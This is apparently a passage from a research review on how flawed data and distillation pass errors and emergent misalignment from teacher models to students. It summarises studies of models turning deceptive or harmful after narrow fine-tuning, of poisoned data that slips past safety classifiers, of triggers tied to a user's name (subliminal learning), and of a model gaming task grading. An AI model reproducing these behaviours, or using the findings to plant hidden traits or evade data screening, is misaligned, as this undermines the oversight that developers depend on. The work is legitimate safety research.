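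Both accounts can be partly right. Fine-tuning could strengthen a character that becomes active mainly on requests that resemble the training data. A request's distance from the training data predicts where the model misbehaves, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code should produce malice instead of just more insecure code. Distance also barely predicted the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the harmfulness of the answers by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale.

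Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, consider the cause an open question, partly because supporters of different explanations have used different models, data and training settings. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets using the same procedure and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hallucination. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could behave very differently, so a developer can't tell from that rate whether a model has become abusive or has started to make things up.

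### Which examples do the damage

Bad examples differ in how much misalignment they cause. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence functions, the method that Luo and colleagues used for abstention, to estimate how much each example in OpenAI's sets of wrong advice contributed to misalignment. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all 5,900 examples of wrong career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the most influence lowered it to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the least raised it to almost 55%.

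The increase is understandable because every remaining example was still bad advice, and the more influential ones now made up a larger share of the data. Even training on a random 5% of the full set, about 295 examples, misaligned the model slightly more than training on all of it. When the 5% was chosen deliberately, the misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on the examples. These small sets contained only bad advice, so the result doesn't mean that a dataset with 5% bad answers and 95% good ones would have the same effect.

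The most influential examples weren't simply the ones that looked most harmful. When the researchers removed the 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful, misalignment didn't change significantly. The most influential examples also differed between models. Influence scores from one model helped to filter data for another, but less well than the second model's own scores.

### Correcting bad examples instead of deleting them

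A developer who finds bad examples can delete or correct them. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared the two methods on the same examples. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and the same number of harmless conversations. He picked some of the bad examples at random and either deleted them or replaced their answers with correct ones written by another model. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to 56 general questions, averaged over three training runs.

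| Share of bad examples changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting even half of the bad examples barely helped. Correcting them helped more at every level, though with only three runs the difference at 10% could be due to chance. Correction also improved the models' answers to new medical questions. It outperformed deletion by 5.1 points in a second model and by 14.9 points for bad financial advice.

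One possible reason is that after deletion, all the remaining medical answers are still bad, so a model that treats medical questions as one group has no example of a good answer. Correcting half of the bad medical answers instead makes half of the medical examples good. Deleting bookings with a guessed date has the same drawback.

Epifano ran several controls to work out what made the difference. Rewording the bad answers without correcting them didn't help. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding as many correct answers to different medical questions gave a broad misbehaviour rate of 23.1%, between the rates for deletion and correction. Adding model-written answers to questions about subjects such as bicycles and pets gave 21.8%, so good answers on other subjects also reduced broad misbehaviour. But medical answers improved most when he corrected the medical examples.

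Corrections also worked on a model that was already misaligned. When Epifano trained such a model for 107 more steps, its misalignment rate fell to 2.4% with corrected medical answers and 2.5% with correct answers to other medical questions, but only to 14.9% with general conversations. He didn't test prompts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found that misbehaviour can persist on such prompts after a repair.

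His results fit those of Luo and colleagues, who found that replacing influential responses changed a model's behaviour much more than deleting them. But Epifano also found a simpler way to choose which examples to correct. When he corrected the 10% of bad examples that an LLM judge rated most harmful, misalignment fell to 22.3%. Correcting the same number of examples chosen by an influence method left it at 25.1%, partly because that method also selected 159 harmless ones. Paulo and colleagues found instead that a harmfulness rating worked less well for choosing examples, but all of their examples were bad and the methods they compared differed from Epifano's.

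### Whether honest mistakes would have the same effect

In these experiments, a teacher model was instructed to write bad answers, and nearly all of them served the same purpose, such as giving a user confident advice that could harm them. When a teacher model is used to write helpful answers, most of them are correct, and the mistakes have no common purpose. Several experiments help show how much this difference matters.

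The apparent intent of the examples matters a lot. A harmless explanation prevents most of the broad misbehaviour, but not always all of it. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a course on security. These models didn't misbehave on the usual questions. Dubiński and colleagues later asked models trained on this data questions that mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o models only 0.3%, while models trained on secure code gave almost none.

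Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, obtained a similar result by adding an instruction to each training example. With an instruction that the model's code often had "a subtle error of some sort", training on insecure code produced much less misalignment. A nearly identical instruction that didn't mention errors had no such effect. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the bad code less surprising, so training changes the model less overall. Synthetic data used in practice has no such instruction to explain its errors.

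Training data without malicious content can also cause misalignment. Tan and colleagues misaligned models by training them on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two harmless sets of odd preferences and found misaligned answers in 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent responses. Low rates of misalignment after training on wrong answers may therefore have little to do with the errors. Ordinary good data seems safer. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on good answers to the same requests used in their bad datasets, misalignment stayed near zero.

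The experiment closest to a test of honest mistakes used human errors. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions from public software and on 5,039 poor human answers to mathematics questions. Some models gave misaligned answers, but those models had also become incoherent. Among models that stayed coherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. Good human data had nearly the same effect as bad human data, and neither raised the toxic persona much.

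This suggests that honest errors are much less dangerous than deliberate ones, but the data differed in style as well as intent. When GPT-4o lightly reworded some of the human data, the resulting models were less incoherent and less misaligned, so unfamiliar wording may have caused some of both problems. The experiment didn't include mistakes made by a teacher model, which come in fluent, familiar text. The researchers don't rule out that human data with clearer ill intent could cause emergent misalignment.

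### Errors the student doesn't believe

The danger of a mistake in training data may depend on what the student model already knows. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They had a model write wrong answers, asked it three times to make them more wrong, and sorted the results into five levels. For a problem whose answer is 108, a mildly wrong solution gave 110 and a much worse one gave 324.

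The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest errors in mathematics, and to more than 60% after training on the most severe. In all four subjects, misalignment rose as the training answers became less believable to the original model. The researchers think the harm comes from teaching a model to state claims it still represents as false.

The researchers tested this by changing single facts. For each of 12 recent events, they made two sets of answers that stated the same false outcome. The writer of one set was told to assert the falsehood, and the writer of the other was given a coherent story in which it was true. The researchers removed these instructions before training. For 11 of the 12 facts, the story-based set produced less misalignment, and it generally left the student believing less in the true outcome.

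This seems to contradict OpenAI's result, in which subtle errors caused slightly more misbehaviour than obvious ones. However, GPT-4o wrote OpenAI's subtle errors on request, so it probably recognised many of them as wrong. Those errors could also hurt people, which may separately affect the trained model's behaviour, whether or not the answers are plausible.

If belief matters this much, the mistakes that teacher and student share should cause little broad misbehaviour. These are also the mistakes that LLM judges miss most often. A strong student trained on a weaker teacher's output could be at greater risk, because it would recognise more of the mistakes. Researchers who trained students on wrong mathematics traces mostly measured the students' accuracy, so they could have missed any broad misbehaviour. A guessed booking date differs because the student has no true date to believe in. None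 of these experiments involved guessed details in tool calls.

Safety filters don't reliably find this kind of data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any set of false facts, and an LLM judge at most 1.2%. Anthropic also found that data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model. A method that read the model's internal activity did respond to the falsehoods, but it couldn't identify which of the two versions would do more harm.

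Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had more success by asking whether the flaws in a dataset point in a common direction. They had a model read a sample of the data and rate how coherently the sample pushed towards each of 16 kinds of bad behaviour, as opposed to containing scattered noise. Each dataset's highest rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of bad behaviours that appeared after training. This fits the idea that scattered mistakes are less dangerous, but the researchers had planted the bad behaviour in their flawed datasets, so they didn't test honest mistakes separately.

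Removing suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public set of conversations, usually improved the trained models' results on multiple-choice questions about behaviour, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. Filtering that helps with deliberately bad data may therefore do little for ordinary data.

For a direct test, researchers could collect one teacher's real mistakes, have the same teacher write deliberately wrong answers and correct answers to the same requests, and then train a copy of the student on each of the three sets. If the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, they would have to check about 60,000 answers to collect 6,000 mistakes, the number of wrong answers in each of OpenAI's datasets.

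## Distillation experiments in which the teacher's errors are known

Researchers can train a teacher to make one particular mistake at a known rate, then measure how often its students make the same mistake. This avoids the work of collecting a teacher's real mistakes.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teachers to make a known error on a simple task. A model receives eight products or reviews, each with an ID, and returns a list that gives every item a score. The researchers fine-tuned the teachers on lists of this kind, after removing the eighth item from about a fifth of them. The teachers then ended the list one item early in 19% to 22% of their sampled outputs. Before distillation, the students, which were smaller models from the same families, did so in at most one of 808 samples. The short list parses correctly and contains only real IDs, so a format check that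 doesn't count the items will pass it.

### Forward and reverse KL

The students learned from these teachers in three ways. The first was fine-tuning, with the usual loss, on lists the teacher had written. The other two were versions of on-policy distillation, in which the student wrote the list and the teacher supplied a correction at every token. These two versions differed in the direction of the KL divergence between teacher and student.

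Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability for it. In practice, the teacher picks the next token at each point in the student's list, and training makes the student more likely to produce that token. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability instead. NVIDIA's on-policy method uses reverse KL, with the teacher scoring the tokens that the student wrote.

The difference matters most for something the student rarely does. After the seventh item, the model either continues the list or closes it. Let q be the teacher's probability of closing the list there and p the student's. The log-odds of closing, written logit p, is log(p/(1 − p)). If training could adjust this one decision separately, each visit to it would change the student's log-odds by the learning rate times

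forward KL: 2(q − p)

reverse KL: 2p(1 − p)(logit q − logit p)

Both expressions are zero when p equals q, which fits the earlier result that an unrestricted student copies its teacher either way. But the second has a factor of p, so it is tiny when the student almost never makes the error.

Li and colleagues calculate the push towards the error for a teacher with q = 0.2 and a student with p = 0.0007. Forward KL gives 2 × (0.2 − 0.0007), or about 0.399. For reverse KL, the log-odds are −1.39 for the teacher and −7.26 for the student, a gap of 5.88. Multiplying the gap by 2 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 gives about 0.0082, so the push is almost 50 times as strong under forward KL. If the student already made the error 10% of the time, the two values would be much closer, at 0.200 and 0.146.

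### What the students picked up in 42 steps

The researchers trained each student for 42 steps with each on-policy method, keeping everything else the same. The table shows the rise in the students' error rate in percentage points. Training on the teacher's text took 71 steps and began from an earlier version of the student, so that column mainly shows that the students could learn the error.

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Teacher's text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
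|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | 19.8 | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0% | 20.5 | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0% | 23.2 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 22.6 | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |

Students learned the error in every run with forward KL and in none with reverse KL. Reverse KL did train the students, since it moved their scores for the items closer to the teacher's, but it barely changed when they closed the list. The results were the same when teachers repeated an ID in the middle of the list or wrote a wrong number in a database query. They also held for teachers that ended the list early in 2% to 78% of their outputs.

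The students didn't always copy the content of the error. One teacher added the sentence "This query returns the requested information" after 14.4% of its database queries. Students trained with forward KL kept writing after 25.2% of their queries, but they never wrote that sentence and often wrote a second query instead. Another teacher sometimes gave the seventh item in a list a fixed, made-up ID. Its student gave that item a false ID in 12.3% of lists, but never the teacher's ID. These students had learned to keep writing after a query, or to depart from the real IDs, without learning the teacher's exact text. Similarly, a student of a teacher that guesses booking dates might learn to supply a date but choose different ones, and a developer who searched its outputs for the teacher's exact mistakes would miss these errors.

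### Changing the gradient at one decision

The two methods differ in more than the factor p, so Li and colleagues tested that explanation directly. The decision after the seventh item made up 0.6% of the positions in the Qwen3 student's lists. It accounted for about 0.1% of the training signal under reverse KL, compared with 5% to 14% under forward KL. The researchers enlarged the reverse-KL signal at this decision to the size it has under forward KL, without changing its direction or anything elsewhere in the list.

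The Qwen3 student then made the error in 20% of its lists and the Llama student in 24%. Just tripling the signal at that point raised the Qwen3 student's rate to 7%. In the opposite test, the researchers reduced the forward-KL signal at the decision to the size of the reverse-KL signal, which halved transmission of the error in Qwen3 and stopped it in Llama. The size of the signal at one rare decision is therefore enough to explain why reverse KL failed to pass on the error.

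However, the formula does not accurately predict how fast the error rate changes. At ten times the normal learning rate, it predicts that reverse KL will raise the Qwen3 student's error rate by 9.3 points in 42 steps, but the observed rise was 0.1 points. Training on the rest of the list also changes how the list ends, and the formula does not include this effect.

### When reverse KL does pass on errors

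Reverse KL delays a rare error but doesn't reliably prevent it. After 210 training steps, three of eight Qwen3 students had acquired the error at close to the teacher's rate, while the other five made it in at most one of 800 samples. On the same task, two of eight Olmo students and one of 24 Llama students acquired it. If a developer trains one student and finds no error, another student trained the same way may still acquire it.

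A student learns the teacher's mistake much faster if it already makes that mistake occasionally. Among Qwen3 students prepared with different starting error rates, the rate rose by only 1 point in 42 steps from a start of 0.05%, but by almost 12 points from 0.11%. For Qwen3.5-4B, the change from slow to fast learning came at a starting rate somewhere between 0.09% and 0.33%. Reverse KL therefore gives little protection against mistakes that teacher and student share. For example, a student that guesses a missing booking date once in 200 requests could soon guess as often as its teacher.

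Correcting a common mistake can introduce a rare one. In one test, the student at first often ran past the end of the list but never stopped early. Learning from the faulty teacher corrected the overruns but made the student stop too early in 9% of lists. A teacher without the fault corrected the overruns just as well and caused no early stops.

A longer run on mathematics suggests that the delay may not apply to ordinary habits. The student adopted phrases typical of its teacher no matter how rarely it had used them before. But most of these phrases combined words the student already used, and the run had about 57 times the training budget.

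The formula applies equally to right and wrong behaviour, so reverse KL should also be slow to teach a good habit the student lacks, such as asking for a missing date. Li and colleagues didn't test this.

Greedy tests missed the inherited error in Qwen3. Its students produced almost perfect lists under greedy decoding, but ended about as many sampled lists early as their teacher did. We would expect this from an error with a probability of 20%. The greedy lists got worse in Llama and Olmo, so greedy tests sometimes detect the error. The researchers recommend also measuring error rates on sampled outputs.

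A teacher can grade a student's text wrongly even if its own text is good. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) had students write 16 reasoning traces per question, then compared the total penalty that reverse KL would give to right and wrong traces. In mathematics, Gemma-3-12B gave the wrong trace the smaller penalty 23% to 27% of the time. On a set of graduate-level questions, three Qwen3 teachers did so 60% to 66% of the time, and the largest did worst. The penalty is summed over a trace's tokens, so differences in length may explain part of this.

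### Translation students that hallucinate more

An artificial error in a short list is easy to measure, but real failures may not spread in the same way. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, studied failures that translation models developed on their own. For each of five language pairs, they trained a large teacher on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, then trained a smaller student on the teacher's translations of the same sentences. They also trained a baseline model of the student's size on the original translations to show how the student would have turned out without the teacher.

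The students translated better than the baselines on average, but they failed more often in unusual ways. One such failure is a loop, where the model repeats a pair of words ten times or more. For example, a student translated an English sentence about stewards into German as "Die Heiligen sind in der Regel in der Regel" and so on. Students produced 31% more loops than the baselines, though the increase varied widely and didn't appear for Polish to English. They also looped more than their teachers. Part of this difference comes from the students' size, because the baselines looped more than the teachers too.

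In the other kind of hallucination, a model gives the same translation for at least five different sentences. Students did this 13.8% more often than the baselines but less often than their teachers. So distillation made both failures more common than ordinary training did, but students exceeded their teachers' rate only for loops. The medical student model also exceeded its teacher, in its case by making more false statements.

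Students also reproduced more of the original translations from memory. Dankers and Raunak looked for sentences where a model completed the original translation after seeing at most three quarters of the source. Among the translations that a model reproduced exactly, the share of such cases was 57% higher in students than in baselines. This is surprising because students saw only the 18% of original translations that their teachers reproduced. One student had also memorised a mistake from its teacher's text. It added the name of a website to a translation even when the researchers had removed that name from the source.

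On poor-quality sentence pairs, however, the students' translations scored higher than those of both the baselines and the teachers on an automatic measure of quality. The teacher had replaced many bad translations with better ones, and the student then did not learn some of the remaining noise. Distillation can therefore remove scattered errors while spreading systematic ones.

To reduce the loops, the researchers first improved the teacher by briefly fine-tuning it on 500,000 translations that it reproduced almost exactly and with high confidence. Its students then looped 59% less, with little change in average quality. Fine-tuning the teacher on random sentences didn't reduce the loops.

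### Overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A student can learn its teacher's confidence without acquiring its knowledge. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026), the teacher was 74.5% confident on average but only 44.7% accurate. A small student trained on the teacher's probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. The student was also overconfident, although the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from about 30 points to 21.

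Confidence labels can also contain errors. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes students that learned to state a confidence with each answer. One student's labels were the share of repeated attempts that gave the same answer. On 13.4% of the questions, these labels understated the real accuracy by 38 points, and the paper reports that the student understated it too.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation in which teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher also sees a solution or a worked demonstration. This extra information justifies the teacher's confidence, but the student learns to sound equally sure without it, much as the students in Lee and colleagues' experiments learned to state answers before deriving them.

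| Model and task | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science, before | 89.7% | 31.0% | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, science, after | 97.2% | 49.1% | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use, before | 97.1% | 64.7% | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use, after | 99.6% | 67.6% | 32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science, before | 83.1% | 33.8% | 49.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science, after | 88.2% | 45.2% | 43.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use, before | 91.1% | 54.4% | 36.7 |
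| Olmo-3-7B, tool use, after | 98.1% | 67.6% | 30.5 |

In Zhang and colleagues' own figures, confidence rose after this training in all four cases, but accuracy rose more, so the gap shrank each time. The figures therefore don't support their claim that the training makes overconfidence worse. A better argument for harm is that confidence can stop distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Before training on tool use, Qwen3-8B gave a right answer strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in 39.6% of comparisons. Afterwards it did so in only 8.5%, because it rated every answer as almost certain. In Olmo, this measure improved.

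To correct this, the researchers replaced the confidence in each training example with the share of the student's own attempts that succeeded. On tool use, Qwen3-8B then stated a confidence of 69.9% and was right 70.6% of the time. On science it became underconfident, stating 38.2% but being right 50.0% of the time. The correction works because the success rate measures what the student can do without seeing the solution.

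Training on a single sampled answer per question may also narrow a student's range of answers. Cui and Pei (2026) found this in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* when they distilled GPT-2 into a smaller version of itself, but in another of their experiments the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's. Using several of the teacher's answers per question brought the students closer to the correct answers. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that, for agents that act over many steps, it is still largely untested whether calibration carries over to smaller students.

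### Students that beat their teachers

Some student models do much better than the flawed teacher they learn from. The best-known experiments are in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023), which studied how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves. A small model stood in for the human supervisor. Burns and colleagues trained it on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones.

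They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the large student model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), notes that the student was right even on hard problems where the supervisor had failed.

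The usual explanation is that the large model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the weak labels mainly show it which task to do. This resembles the mathematics experiments in which students gained from wrong traces. Adding a loss term that favours the student's own confident predictions raised the recovered share to nearly 80%. But this could help only where those predictions were better than the labels, and it would strengthen any mistake the two models shared. The results were also much worse when the student had to learn which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer.

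Later work examined which of the supervisor's errors a student picks up. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested whether the similarity between supervisor and student predicts the student's gain, using 12 pairs of smaller models on 15 tasks. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, cite it as evidence that the gain depends on how complementary the two models' knowledge is, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

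Li and Cai also prove a version of this for simple students. They consider a student that can represent only some patterns and fits the labels as closely as those patterns allow. The supervisor's error then splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. The student's expected squared error is

A + (size of the part it can represent)²

where A is the error it would have after training on perfect labels. The student ignores the other part, and it beats its supervisor if the square of that part is larger than A. In one of their examples, supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations. The student's error is 3 if the larger part of the mistakes is of a kind it can't represent, and 6 if it can. Supervisors that look equally good can therefore produce a student that is better than they are or one that is worse.

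Unlabelled data isn't always enough to tell which case applies. Li and Cai construct two situations in which each supervisor gives exactly the same labels in both, but the correct labels differ and so does the best choice of supervisor. Developers need some correct labels to tell the two situations apart.

A large language model can represent complicated patterns, so limited capacity alone is unlikely to filter out a habit as simple as filling in a missing date. Other theories rely on conditions such as regularisation, which keeps the student from fitting every label, and early stopping, which ends training before the student has absorbed the supervisor's errors (*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2026). The early-stopping explanation fits the results of ErrOPD, in which students trained with reverse KL had not learned an error by step 42, but some had by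 step 210.

### Traits passed on without visible errors

A teacher can also influence a student through data that contains no errors. Cloud and colleagues (2026) discovered *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a trait from text unrelated to it. For instance, a teacher that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on the lists comes to prefer owls too. The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. A reviewer can't find anything wrong with the lists, because nothing in them is false or about owls.

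Li and colleagues cite a finding that reverse KL passes on this kind of misalignment more strongly than ordinary fine-tuning does, which is the opposite of their own result for rare errors. They suggest that such a trait may spread through decisions the student makes often, where reverse KL gives a strong signal.

In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed that the effect of teacher-generated data can depend on the clean examples around it. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists, which contained no German, never answered in German. After the researchers added similar lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German in 72% of cases if the prompt mentioned Michael,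 and never if it mentioned another name or none.

The change comes from the contrast between the two kinds of example rather than from more training, since training for equally long on the first lists alone still had no effect. When every list comes from the German-speaking teacher and mentions Michael, the trait could belong to either the name or the task of continuing numbers. In the researchers' simplified model, training then links the trait mostly to the task, so it doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists involve the same task without the name or the trait, which leaves only the name to account for the trait.

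A student learns any behavioural boundary this way, including the one between booking requests with and without a date. In the German experiment, the clean data supplied the contrast for an undesirable boundary. In Dubiński and colleagues' work, harmless recipes similarly limited where the model misbehaved, but models became misaligned even without clean data.

The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on bird names that are no longer in use, again in answers to Michael. Trained on these examples alone, the model wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to prompts with that name. Adding examples with current bird names for other users raised the rate to 71.9%. In another test, the examples showed a model gaming the grading of small tasks after an instruction to do so. Under the same instruction, the student gave misaligned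 answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. Mixing in honest answers without the instruction raised the rate to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed near the untrained model's level, so a test without the unusual wording would have missed the change.

Clean data has little effect unless it resembles the suspicious data. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions and answers produced no German, though some ordinary datasets slightly increased misalignment in the grading experiment. The language models were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers had constructed the data to carry a trait.

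A developer who combines several teachers could create the same kind of contrast by accident, although nothing comparable has been shown for a teacher's accidental errors. For example, one teacher might guess missing dates and write all the restaurant bookings, while a more careful teacher writes the hotel bookings. The student could learn to guess missing dates for restaurants but ask for them for hotels, and a test with only hotel requests would not reveal the guessing. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that reveal which model wrote an example, although they haven't tested this. It wouldn't help here, because the student can recognise a restaurant booking from the request itself.
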